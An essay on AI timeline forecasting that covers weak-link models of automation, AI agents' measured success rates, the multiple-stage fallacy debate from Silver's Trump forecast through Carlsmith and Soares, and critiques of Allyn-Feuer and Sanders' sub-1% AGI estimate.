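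LeCun's argument fails for much practical work because errors can be corrected. An agent that writes a wrong line of code can run the program, see it crash and fix the line. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems. Failed attempts at such a task help the agent work out what to try next, as the clicks in Simon's defective safe help the safecracker.

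An agent can also start again. If it has a 12% chance of completing a 20-step task, it has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The set of attempts is disjunctive because only one has to succeed, although each attempt is still conjunctive. Someone still has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy for a program with good tests and hard for a research plan. Retrying also doesn't help with tasks that the agent always fails.

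Longer projects may need abilities that shorter ones don't. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* compares two software projects that its author helped lead. The first version of Google Docs took about one person-year, and the team fixed problems as they arose. Scalyr, a system for analysing log data, took about a hundred person-years. Its engineers had to find single changes that removed whole categories of faults, and they relied on years of experience with the system. If each subtask goes to a separate agent that then forgets it, no agent gains that experience, even if every subtask succeeds. One reader replied that AI research may be easier to automate than large software products, since a typical research project lasts only three or four months.

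### How a weak link holds back the whole

If only some of the parts improve, the whole may hardly improve. The economist Michael Kremer described one version of this in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In Kremer's model, each worker performs one task, and a worker's quality is the average share of the product's value that survives that task. Output is proportional to all the workers' qualities multiplied together. Ten workers at 95% preserve 60% of the value, but if one of them drops to 50%, the team preserves only 32%.

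An improvement is worth more when the other parts are good. Raising one worker from 80% to 90% adds 6.3 percentage points of value if the other nine are at 95%, but only 0.02 points if they are at 50%. Kremer used this to explain why highly skilled workers tend to work together, and why wages differ so much between rich and poor countries. In such a process, automating one task well raises the value of improving the remaining tasks.

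Kremer's weak link spoils the product. A weak link can also just be slow, and Amdahl's law, which comes from a 1967 argument by the computer designer Gene Amdahl, covers that case. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. Making 90% of the work ten times faster speeds up the whole 5.3 times. Making the same 90% infinitely fast speeds it up only tenfold, because the other tenth takes as long as before.

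The limit on the overall speedup rises sharply as the share of work that isn't sped up shrinks. The limit is twofold when half the work can be made infinitely fast, tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%, and at 100% there is no limit. Automation that spreads steadily from task to task can therefore have modest effects for a long time and very large ones near the end.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti applied this reasoning to the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They assume that people can't easily make up for too little of one task by doing more of another. Machines improve quickly at the automated tasks, but people improve more slowly at the rest, which holds back output. In their model, fitted to the history of US automation, AI makes growth accelerate, but slowly. Output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher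 in 2060. The result depends on how long people keep doing some of the tasks, and history offers limited evidence about that because machines have never done all the work.

### How success varies across AI research

AI research has many stages, including generating ideas, testing, running experiments and debugging. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* notes that problems at any stage can slow the process, and that the tasks hardest to automate could limit progress as they take up more of researchers' time.

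OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that agents do much better at some stages than others. As EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without human help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. If the results were independent, a project that needed one task of each kind would succeed without human help about 20% of the time. Raising the 79% rate to 100% would increase the project's success rate only to 25%, while raising the 25% rate to 50% would increase it to about 40%.

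OpenAI also sorted the tasks by how long they would take a person.

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | October rate if success squared when length doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | n/a |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 21% |

Under Ord's constant failure rate, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so 46% should become about 21%. The actual figure is much higher, at 35%. Error correction could explain the difference, but so could how researchers choose what to delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) similarly cautions that the rise since March could reflect better choices of tasks as well as better models.

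Judgment may limit AI agents more than coding does. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI researchers interviewed by the company still criticised the agents' research judgment. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, such as designing new tests for AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff did not consider any of the AI-designed tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who looked only at the week-long software tasks would miss these weaknesses in judgment.

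### Reorganising work around the weak link

People can strengthen a weak link by changing how they work. *O-Ring Automation*, by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, adds this to Kremer's model by having each worker divide a limited amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend the freed time on the others and do them better. Automation then strengthens the weak link indirectly, and workers' incomes can rise as long as they still do some of the tasks. Automating one task also changes the benefit of automating the next, so a firm may gain little from adopting machines one at a time and much more from adopting several together. Gradual improvements in machines can therefore lead to a sudden change in how a firm works.

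The computer scientist John Gustafson made a similar objection to Amdahl's law in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988). He pointed out that people with a faster computer usually solve bigger problems instead of solving the same problem sooner. The work that can be split among processors grows with the problem, while the rest often stays about the same size. Gustafson's team at Sandia National Laboratories ran three scientific programs on 1,024 processors and calculated speed-ups of more than 1,000 times. For a problem of fixed size, Amdahl's law would have limited the speed-up to about 200 times.

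AI researchers can do the same by running more experiments when experiments become easier to run, even if coming up with good ideas takes as long as ever. Evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI speeds up more than the work it leads. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, in an index that weights tasks by human working time. If that share had taken no time and nothing else had changed, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1.35 times. METR put Anthropic's recent improvement on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The comparison is rough, because benchmark scores don't measure working speed and METR had no controlled experiment.

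Reorganisation can also create a new weak link, because when agents produce more results, people have to check more of them. OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematical results on October 6, 2026. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts that day.

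## Whether multiplying stages misleads

The chain rule gives the right answer if the conditional probabilities are right. But forecasters have to guess those probabilities, and critics who warn of the multiple-stage fallacy think people tend to guess too low.

### Silver's six stages

The original example is an August 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican candidate for president: an early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame around the party convention. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage. Six 50% chances multiply to about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

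Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk nonprofit, named the fallacy in a Facebook post in March 2016. By then Trump had passed four of the six stages. If he still had a 50% chance of passing each of the last two, his chance of winning the nomination should have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky accepted that a low estimate in 2015 might have been reasonable, but he objected to the method and described three faults in it.

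Yudkowsky thought the most important mistake is failing to condition far enough on earlier successes. A forecaster estimating Trump's chance of passing a late stage should assume that he has already passed the early ones, in which case he is probably a stronger candidate than he had seemed. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had instead imagined the Trump of August 2015 competing in the spring primaries. He thought that even people who know the rule make this mistake, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs less than living through one.

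People are also reluctant to give probabilities near one. Suppose an outcome has a 90% chance and someone splits it into 20 stages. The stages must average 99.5% each, but a forecaster who thinks it immodest to exceed 95% will arrive at 36% or less. A sceptic can exploit this reluctance by adding more stages. Yudkowsky noted that the market price implied something like a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates, then an 80% chance that he would win the convention. Both numbers would have sounded overconfident to people who had read about overconfidence.

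The remaining fault is leaving out alternative routes to the outcome. Multiplying the stages' probabilities gives the probability that all the stages happen, which is too low if the outcome can also occur when one of them fails. Yudkowsky didn't think this had mattered much in Silver's case.

### How people judge joint events

People who judge a joint event by feel, without writing down its parts, tend to make the opposite mistake. In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) asked people to choose between gambles. One required drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red. Another required drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, although these gave them a 48% chance of winning and the single draw gave them 50%. Most also preferred the single draw to a gamble with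 a 52% chance, which required at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red. Bar-Hillel concluded that people's estimates stay too close to the probabilities of the individual draws, so they overestimate conjunctive events and underestimate disjunctive ones.

These gambles differed by only two percentage points, so the choices show the direction of the bias but not its size. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) measured its size in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*. Twenty-nine students watched a computer draw marbles from several boxes, then estimated the chance of getting a particular kind of marble from each of two boxes. Their estimates for single boxes were only three or four points too high on average, but those for two boxes together were 17 or 18 points too high. More experience with the boxes didn't reduce this error.

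Most of the students seemed to average the two probabilities, giving more weight to the lower one, when they should have multiplied them. For chances of 50% and 80%, the right answer is 40%, but an average that gives four fifths of the weight to the lower number is 56%. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people often judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two alone, though it can't be. Averaging would also explain this error.

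In a second experiment, Nilsson and colleagues let some students see their own estimates for the single boxes while they judged two boxes together. These students overestimated by 8 points on average, compared with 20 for those who relied on memory. Seeing the separate estimates therefore helped, even though nobody multiplied them for the students.

This is evidence in favour of staged estimates, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's main objection. The experiments tested whether people combine known probabilities correctly, while Yudkowsky doubted that people can work out the conditional probabilities in the first place. In the experiments, a marble from one box carried no information about the next box. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* (Maguire et al., 2018) points out that people learn nothing from purely random events such as dice rolls, but do learn something when a candidate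 wins a primary. People could easily be too optimistic about a plan when they judge it as a whole and too pessimistic when they judge it in stages.

### Kaufman's defence

Yudkowsky criticised a different estimate most harshly. The programmer and blogger Jeff Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics would work for him, meaning that an organisation would freeze him after death and people in the future would revive him. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), checking his estimate against each alleged fault.

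His probabilities were already conditional. For example, his figure for the cryonics organisation going out of business was the chance of that happening given that society had not collapsed. He saw only one plausible route to revival, scanning his brain and simulating it, and he put the chance of reviving his body below 0.1% because the chemicals that protect it during freezing are so toxic. He did admit to a version of the fault about middling probabilities. His first model had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, and he had since corrected this. He also denied looking for reasons to doubt cryonics, saying he had wanted it to work and would have signed up if the answer had come out high enough.

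One commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought that Kaufman had still not conditioned enough on the earlier stages succeeding. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would also make someone more likely to develop the technology for revival. The commenter thought that nine of the ten remaining risks should shrink. Kaufman, who had about thirty probabilities to adjust in this way, agreed that such adjustments are hard and that people should take staged predictions less seriously as a result.

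Kaufman nevertheless thought that staging usually helps. Businesses use it to predict how many website visitors will become customers, by estimating the share who continue at each step, and in his experience this works much better than guessing the overall rate. This case is favourable because a business can measure each rate among the people who reached that step, so the data are already conditional. Forecasters cannot take such measurements for a single election or the arrival of AGI.

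Another commenter, who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research project, remembered its best forecasters using staged estimates all the time. This suggests that good forecasters can use staged estimates, but not that doing so made them better. The evidence against staged estimates is no stronger. Kaufman noted that Yudkowsky had offered only two examples, and asked for more. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues that staged estimates are systematically too low, but concedes there is little good evidence for this from actual forecasts.

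### Soares's restatement and the replies

The dispute moved to AI when Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, multiplied the probabilities of six premises to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and got about 5%. Nate Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, objected that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the question. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lay between the two, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the multi-step format.

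Soares estimated 77% with a three-step version of the argument and 69% with all six steps. He took the drop as a sign that he too had not conditioned enough on the earlier steps. But those eight points are few compared with the gap between his 69% and the 5% Carlsmith got from the same six steps. Carlsmith's estimate stayed at about 5% when he cut the argument from six steps to three, although he may have chosen the numbers to match. The number of stages therefore explains little of the difference between the two men, who mainly disagreed about AI.

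Carlsmith replied that some claims really are conjunctive. A prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning during a shark attack should get a very low probability, and multiplying is the right way to calculate it. He thought the skill lay in dividing an argument where it naturally divides. If several stages share a common cause, that cause should become its own premise. In Trump's case, a forecaster could have estimated the probability that he was a very effective campaigner, then estimated his chances both if he was and if he wasn't.

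The common cause can also be the forecaster's poor judgment. *Multiple stages of fallacy* gives the example of a trader who bets against the market on Microsoft, Walmart and Pfizer and loses each time. After three losses, the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, even if the reasons for each trade were unrelated. Similarly, a sceptic who has been wrong about the first three stages of someone else's prediction should trust that person more about the fourth, even if the sceptic doesn't know why the earlier doubts were wrong.

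More recently, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog multiplied five stages to get a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI would kill or disempower everyone. He said that he had conditioned each stage on the earlier ones, and that people also make the opposite error of forgetting to multiply. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful, but replied that intending to condition on earlier stages isn't enough to avoid the mistake. Harms also pointed to routes to catastrophe that the five stages left out, such as people using an obedient AI to cause one. Bentham's Bulldog had separately put that possibility at 8%, about three times his 2.6% estimate for misaligned AI.

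### The mirror-image error

A long list of ways an outcome could happen can also make it look too likely. Suppose a project could fail in 20 independent ways, each with a 2% chance. The chance that at least one of them happens is 33%. A forecaster who overestimates each chance as 5% will get 64%, or 100% if they add the chances together. If the failures share a cause and would all happen together, the chance that the project fails is the same as the chance of any one of them.

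This is the multiple-stage fallacy restated in terms of failure. A plan that needs six things to go right fails if any of them goes wrong, so Silver's estimate that Trump had a 1.6% chance of success also implied a 98.4% chance that at least one obstacle would stop him. Rewording an estimate doesn't correct it. Carlsmith had included a version of his argument that listed ways for humanity to avoid catastrophe, partly so that readers wouldn't favour low numbers merely to seem sceptical. Soares replied that this version still described many ways to survive and only one way to reach catastrophe. His remedy was to compare it with an argument in which several things must all go right for humanity to survive.

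Harms gave an example in which carelessly dividing a forecast into stages exaggerates a danger. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligent AI in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. A forecaster who knows nothing specific about 2093 might cautiously put the chance of surviving that year at 99%, and do the same for every other year. But 0.99¹⁰⁰ is 37%, so these estimates imply a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. The forecaster has ignored the fact that humanity's survival through 2092 would be strong evidence about its chances in 2093.

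Bar-Hillel's participants made the opposite mistake, underestimating the chance that at least one of several things would happen. They judged the whole event by feel, so their answers stayed close to the chance of a single draw. Someone who estimates a probability for each item on a list and then combines them will avoid that mistake, but small errors in the estimates accumulate as the list grows. People who call the case for an outcome "disjunctive" without giving any probabilities may be exaggerating in the same way, and readers have no figures to check.

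### When a staged estimate is sound

A forecaster can trust a staged estimate if every stage is necessary and each probability takes full account of success in the earlier stages. If a stage is not necessary, the forecaster has to add the probability of the routes that avoid it. The forecaster can check the probabilities by merging two neighbouring stages and estimating them as one. If the result is well above the product of the two separate estimates, at least one of the three estimates is wrong.

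Silver's last two stages would have failed this check. He gave each a 50% chance, but to match the market's 74%, they had to average 86%, given success in the first four. Changing only those two numbers would have raised his original estimate from 1.6% to 4.6%. But passing each earlier stage should also have raised the chance of passing the next.

One way to calculate this is to add a separate premise about Trump's campaigning, as Carlsmith suggests. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump was a very effective campaigner who would pass each stage 90% of the time, and an 80% chance that he was an ordinary one who would pass each stage 40% of the time. Before the race, his chance of passing any given stage is then 50%, the figure Silver used. The table shows how the chances change as Trump passes each stage.

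| Stage | Silver's estimate | Chance given success in all earlier stages |
|---|---|---|
| Free-for-all | 50% | 50% |
| Heightened scrutiny | 50% | 58% |
| Iowa and New Hampshire | 50% | 68% |
| Winnowing | 50% | 77% |
| Delegate accumulation | 50% | 83% |
| Endgame | 50% | 87% |
| All six | 1.6% | 11% |

After four successes, the chance of passing the last two is 72%, close to the market price. These inputs are illustrative and were chosen with hindsight, but they show that Silver could have kept 50% as the overall chance for every stage and still reached an estimate seven times as high. His later views were similar. Fortune (2016) reports that he gave Trump a 12 or 13% chance in early January, before anyone had voted. According to *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016), Silver's review of his mistakes suggested that he should have started at 10 to 12%. Silver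 also acknowledged that he had not built a real statistical model.

The market price is an imperfect test of the last two stages, because by March traders knew that Trump had passed four stages and also how large his victories had been and how weak his rivals looked. But the party's rules also favoured a candidate who had come that far. In Sam Wang's simulation, described in the Princeton Election Consortium's *The GOP's deadline problem*, a candidate averaging 30% of the vote in a field of four could win half the delegates through Super Tuesday, the day in early March when many states vote. Trump had won 24% in Iowa and 35% in New Hampshire.

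The endgame, the sixth stage, was hardly a separate obstacle for a candidate with a majority of delegates. As the Los Angeles Times' *Newsletter* (2016) explained in March, Trump's opponents hoped to deny him that majority and then defeat him on a later ballot, when some of his delegates would be free to switch. Those delegates had to vote for him on the first ballot. If he passed the fifth stage with a majority, he was very likely to pass the sixth, so Silver roughly halved his estimate by treating the sixth as another 50% chance.

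## Timeline forecasts that count required steps or missing breakthroughs

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the probabilities of ten steps and got 0.4%, much as Nate Silver had multiplied six to get his low estimate of Trump's chances. They entered the paper in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. Neither was sceptical of AI in general. Sanders worked at OpenAI, and Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK.

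### The ten steps

Their low estimate depends partly on a demanding definition. The contest asked about AI that could learn nearly all economically valuable tasks and do them at roughly human cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that such systems must be in large-scale use by 2043, for no more than $25 an hour, including the cost of training and any robot bodies. They called this *transformative AGI*. An AI as intelligent as a person that advised governments and wrote well-cited scientific papers would not count if it took too much computing power to run. Robots that could do most physical labour would not count either if they cost more than low-paid workers.

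The table lists their steps. Each probability assumes success in the steps above it, and the last column multiplies them as it goes.

| Step | Chance by 2043 | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| The cost of running AGI falls below $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
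| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by warning people to slow down | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

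The cost step lowers the forecast most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations per second. They gave an 80% chance that AGI would need between a ten-thousandth of that and ten thousand times as much. They also estimated that computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and they expected hardware to improve no more than about a hundredfold within 15 years. Combining the two ranges gave this step a probability of 16%.

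The paper's 0.4% forecast for transformative AGI by 2043 is mostly a claim that twenty years is too short. The paper gives a 41% chance by 2100, and Sanders later guessed, without much thought, that the chance by 2053 was 3%. By that guess, ten more years would make transformative AGI about seven times as likely, because companies would have longer to build chip factories, collect training data and recover from setbacks.

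### Their defence and the objections to it

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer. They checked their own forecast for two of the faults in the multiple-stage fallacy, missing routes and poor conditioning, and found neither. They described the steps without assuming any particular design for AGI, except that it would run on ordinary semiconductor chips. They also adjusted their probabilities to fit a world on its way to AGI, where they expected companies to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today, but also expected higher risks of war, regulation and engineered pandemics. They invited readers to try their own numbers and predicted that few would get above 10%.

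In the online discussion that followed, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that several of the steps were not separate requirements, since plentiful chips and efficient algorithms can each make up for a lack of the other. He compared the method to asking whether the sum of five random quantities will be above average, and answering 1 in 32 because each quantity has to be above its own average. The right answer is 1 in 2 if the quantities are symmetrical. Christiano was in effect accusing Allyn-Feuer and Sanders of treating an incremental problem as a conjunctive one, a mistake that better conditional probabilities would not correct. He withdrew part of the criticism because the cost step allows for algorithms far more efficient than the brain.

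Other readers thought two of the steps were unnecessary. They argued that an AI system doesn't have to learn faster than a person, since developers can copy what one system learns to all the others, and that the world might already have enough chips. Sanders replied that he could not be certain of either claim, so he gave each step less than 100%. But if AGI can arrive without a step, uncertainty about that step is no reason to multiply by its probability. He had a better argument for why learning speed matters, which was that AGI invented in 2038 would have only a few years before the deadline to master jobs that take people much longer to learn, and it could not practise all of them in simulation.

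The most specific complaints about conditioning concerned the derailment risks. Much of the 30% risk from war came from a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where factories made nearly all advanced AI chips. But that step in the forecast assumes that chip production has already expanded massively, and by then Taiwan would probably matter less. Sanders called this a great criticism and agreed that he might have relied too much on where factories were in 2023. Similarly, the estimate for depressions used a historical rate of about one every 200 years, although an economy in which AI did much of the work might behave very differently.

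Christiano also questioned whether war belonged in the list, because a war would make AGI harder to build by 2043 but not impossible. Sanders answered that the 30% covered only wars that would delay AGI past 2043. Christiano still thought the list included events that could slow progress but left out events that could speed it up.

Another commenter calculated how much the missing events could raise the forecast. A race between governments, a breakthrough by an expensive early AGI, or an investment boom might each rescue a project that was going to miss the deadline. If each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the forecast would rise from 0.4% to 14.5%. At 1% each, it would rise to 3.3%. The commenter conceded that rescue might be much less likely than derailment, since a project that is off track could be decades late. Even so, a forecast below 1% is very sensitive to the omission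 of even unlikely events. Sanders agreed that it was reasonable to include them.

Changing a few of the original numbers also makes a large difference.

| Change to the ten steps | Forecast for 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Remove all five derailment risks | 1.1% |
| Remove the faster-learning and chip-production steps | 2.2% |
| Remove those two steps and raise the cost step to 80% | 10.9% |
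| Make those three changes and remove all derailment risks | 28.8% |

Three changes are enough to raise the forecast above 10%, although one of them is very large. Removing all five derailment risks makes the forecast only 2.7 times as high, while raising the cost step to 80% makes it five times as high, so the argument over derailment matters less than its length suggests. Sanders said that he could easily be persuaded to lower his estimate of the brain's computing power somewhat, and that lowering it by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the cost step. This change alone would bring the forecast to between 0.6% and 0.9%.

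### How the steps look in late 2026

The software steps now look easier than they did in 2023. AI agents can finish software tasks that take a person a working week, though their research judgment is still weak. Chip capacity is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At that rate, computing capacity would grow more than a hundredfold in five years.

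Driving was one of the paper's main examples of slow learning. In 2023, Waymo had been working on self-driving cars for 14 years without matching human drivers, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI drivers would be as cheap and capable as human drivers even by 2043. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, Waymo's AI has since driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. The article's writer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a driving licence in Florida. Machines seem to learn physical skills slowly, as the paper claimed, but Waymo has to teach its system only once.

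Robots may be the hardest of the technical steps to judge. Sanders thought existing robot bodies could not do most human jobs even with a human-level AI controlling them. If they could, he argued, companies would already be paying people around the world a dollar an hour to operate them remotely. Christiano thought the limits of current robots mattered less than whether AI could automate research and development, which would radically shorten the wait for AGI and lead to better robots.

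Raising the probabilities of the first three steps to 90%, 70% and 50% because of this progress, and leaving the other seven unchanged, would give a forecast of 3.3%, eight times the original but still below the contest judges' range. The forecast would remain low because of the estimates for robots, chip production and derailment risks, which cover the whole period to 2043, so there has been little time to test them.

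### Counting the insights already found

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed what was still to come, whereas a model built by the Median Group, a small research organisation, starts from what researchers have already found. It assumes that AI advances through *insights*, meaning fundamental gains in understanding that improve AI without using more resources. According to Epoch AI's review of AGI forecasts, the model first dates the discoveries that seem at least as important as long short-term memory, a design that helps a neural network retain information over long sequences. It then fits a straight line to their number since 1945. The user enters the share of necessary insights that researchers have found so far, and the line gives the date of the last insight needed for AGI.

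The forecast depends almost entirely on the share of required insights that researchers have already found. If that share is s, and insights arrived at a constant rate over the 81 years from 1945 to 2026, finding the rest at the same rate will take 81 × (1 − s)/s more years.

| Share of insights found by 2026 | Further wait | Date of the last insight |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 years | 2035 |
| 75% | 27 years | 2053 |
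| 50% | 81 years | 2107 |
| 25% | 243 years | 2269 |
| 10% | 729 years | 2755 |

Nobody knows what share of the required insights researchers have already found, so the model uses a probability distribution over it. In Epoch AI's review, the model gives AGI a 4% chance by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until after the year 3000. These numbers imply a strong belief that most of the insights are still undiscovered. If researchers had found half of them by about 2020, the last one would arrive around 2095, so a 15% chance by 2100 means roughly an 85% chance that they had found less than half. The model bases the speed of progress on the history of past insights, but that history provides no evidence for this belief.

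Epoch AI's staff gave the model only 3% of the weight when they combined five forecasting models. One reason to doubt the model is its straight-line projection, since insights could become rarer if researchers have already made the easy discoveries, or more frequent as the field grows. The model also deliberately leaves out computing power, but the number of insights that AGI requires may depend on how much computing power is available.

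In the discussion of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's paper, one commenter imagined using a physically impossible amount of computing power, 10⁵⁰ calculations in all, to train a single model to predict all recorded human data and play every computer game. The commenter gave this a 50% chance of producing AGI with the algorithms of 2013 and about 80% with those of 2023. On that view, researchers probably already have all the necessary insights, and further ones mainly reduce the computing power required. Sanders put the chance of success on the first try at 0.0%, rounded to the nearest tenth of a percent. Counting past insights more carefully will not resolve such a large disagreement about whether the necessary ones have already been found.

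### What current models may lack

Some researchers argue that AGI needs a particular ability that language models lack, without trying to count all the missing insights. Yann LeCun said before leaving Meta that scaling up language models would not by itself lead to human-level AI. He wants systems that learn a *world model*, an internal model of how actions lead to consequences, by watching and then improve it by acting. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the years from 2020 to 2025 were an age of scaling and that AI has now returned to an age of research, "just with big computers". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that existing techniques might be enough with some innovation, but that there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

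Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points to *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning from experience while in use. Readers of Astral Codex Ten describe him as arguing that a system that has learned by imitating people cannot become a continual learner through further training. Yuan Cao, who left DeepMind to found Unreasonable Labs, thinks language models also need explicit concepts that they can revise, because otherwise they can only recombine existing knowledge. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus similarly expects AGI to combine deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) with something else.

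| Person | Missing ingredient | Number of advances |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Unspecified big ideas | Perhaps none, perhaps one or two |
| LeCun | World models, and learning from action | Two related ones |
| Byrnes | Continual learning | One |
| Cao | Concepts that the system can revise | One |
| Marcus | Something to combine with deep learning | At least one |
| Sutskever | New research in general | No particular number |

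These lists are short, but their items differ. Someone who believed that LeCun, Byrnes and Cao were all correct would have a list of four items, unless a single discovery supplied several of them. For example, a world model might also improve planning and reduce how much practice a system needs, because the system could simulate actions before taking them.

Recent models have some abilities that people once thought were missing. Language models became much better at reasoning, coding and using computers after developers trained them on tasks whose answers a program can check. Transformer credits this method with much of the recent progress, and it did not require replacing the language model. Planning has improved too, although models are still unreliable on many long tasks. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists AI's struggles to run a business among the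 year's evidence about timelines.

The evidence on world models is mixed. In 2022, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. The model developed an internal representation of the board and used it to choose moves. In a later experiment, models learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but their internal maps of the city contained impossible routes. A model can therefore predict well after learning only part of the structure behind its data.

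Cao's claim about new ideas is harder to test. Unreasonable Labs said its system had designed a strong, light and flexible sheet by borrowing the structure of a butterfly's wing. When Transformer's writer and editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, it produced a similar design. Claude's part in the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis also counts against a strong version of the claim, though Cao could reply that the proof began with ideas that had worked elsewhere.

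AI still lacks continual learning and data efficiency. Developers normally stop updating a language model's weights before releasing it, so it doesn't keep learning from its work as an employee would. One reader of Astral Codex Ten suspected that the obstacle was partly economic, because a company that let a model learn on the job would have to start again whenever it bought a newer one. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, questions whether people are better learners than AI in general, or only better at learning what matters in a human world. If it's only the latter, AI might not need to match them.

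### Alexander's reply

People who think that language models cannot become AGI often conclude that AGI is far away. The blogger Scott Alexander argued against that inference in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He accepted for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new *paradigm*, a basic approach as different from today's as language models were from what came before, and asked how long we should expect to wait for one.

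Alexander doesn't expect AGI to require starting from scratch. The brain is a neural network, so AGI will probably use neural networks, and deep learning seems a reasonable way to reproduce the brain's learning on a computer. The missing paradigm might therefore be as large an advance as the transformer of 2017, or at most as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010.

To estimate the wait, he used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a given time will probably last about as long again. The rule follows from one assumption, which is that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between the last advance and the next. There is then a 25% chance that the present lies in the last quarter of the gap. In that case, the time still to come is at most a third of the time already gone. If the last advance came t years ago, the chance that the next arrives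 within x years is

x / (t + x).

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the next advance of that size has a 3/12, or 25%, chance of arriving within three years and a 50% chance of arriving within nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, which was 16 years old, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. Alexander concluded that AGI could still arrive in the late 2020s or early 2030s even if language models are a dead end.

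The same formula also gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance will take more than 27 years. Alexander has shown that a missing paradigm doesn't guarantee a long wait, but the rule doesn't make a short wait likely. If the yearly chance were constant and the average wait were nine years, the chance of an advance within three years would be similar, at 28%, but the chance of waiting more than 27 years would be only 5%.

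The result also depends on which past advance the missing one resembles. Alexander's list of landmarks includes the multi-layer perceptron (an early neural network, 1967) and models that reason step by step before answering (2024).

| Most recent comparable advance | Years before 2026 | Chance of another within 3 years | Chance of another within 10 years |
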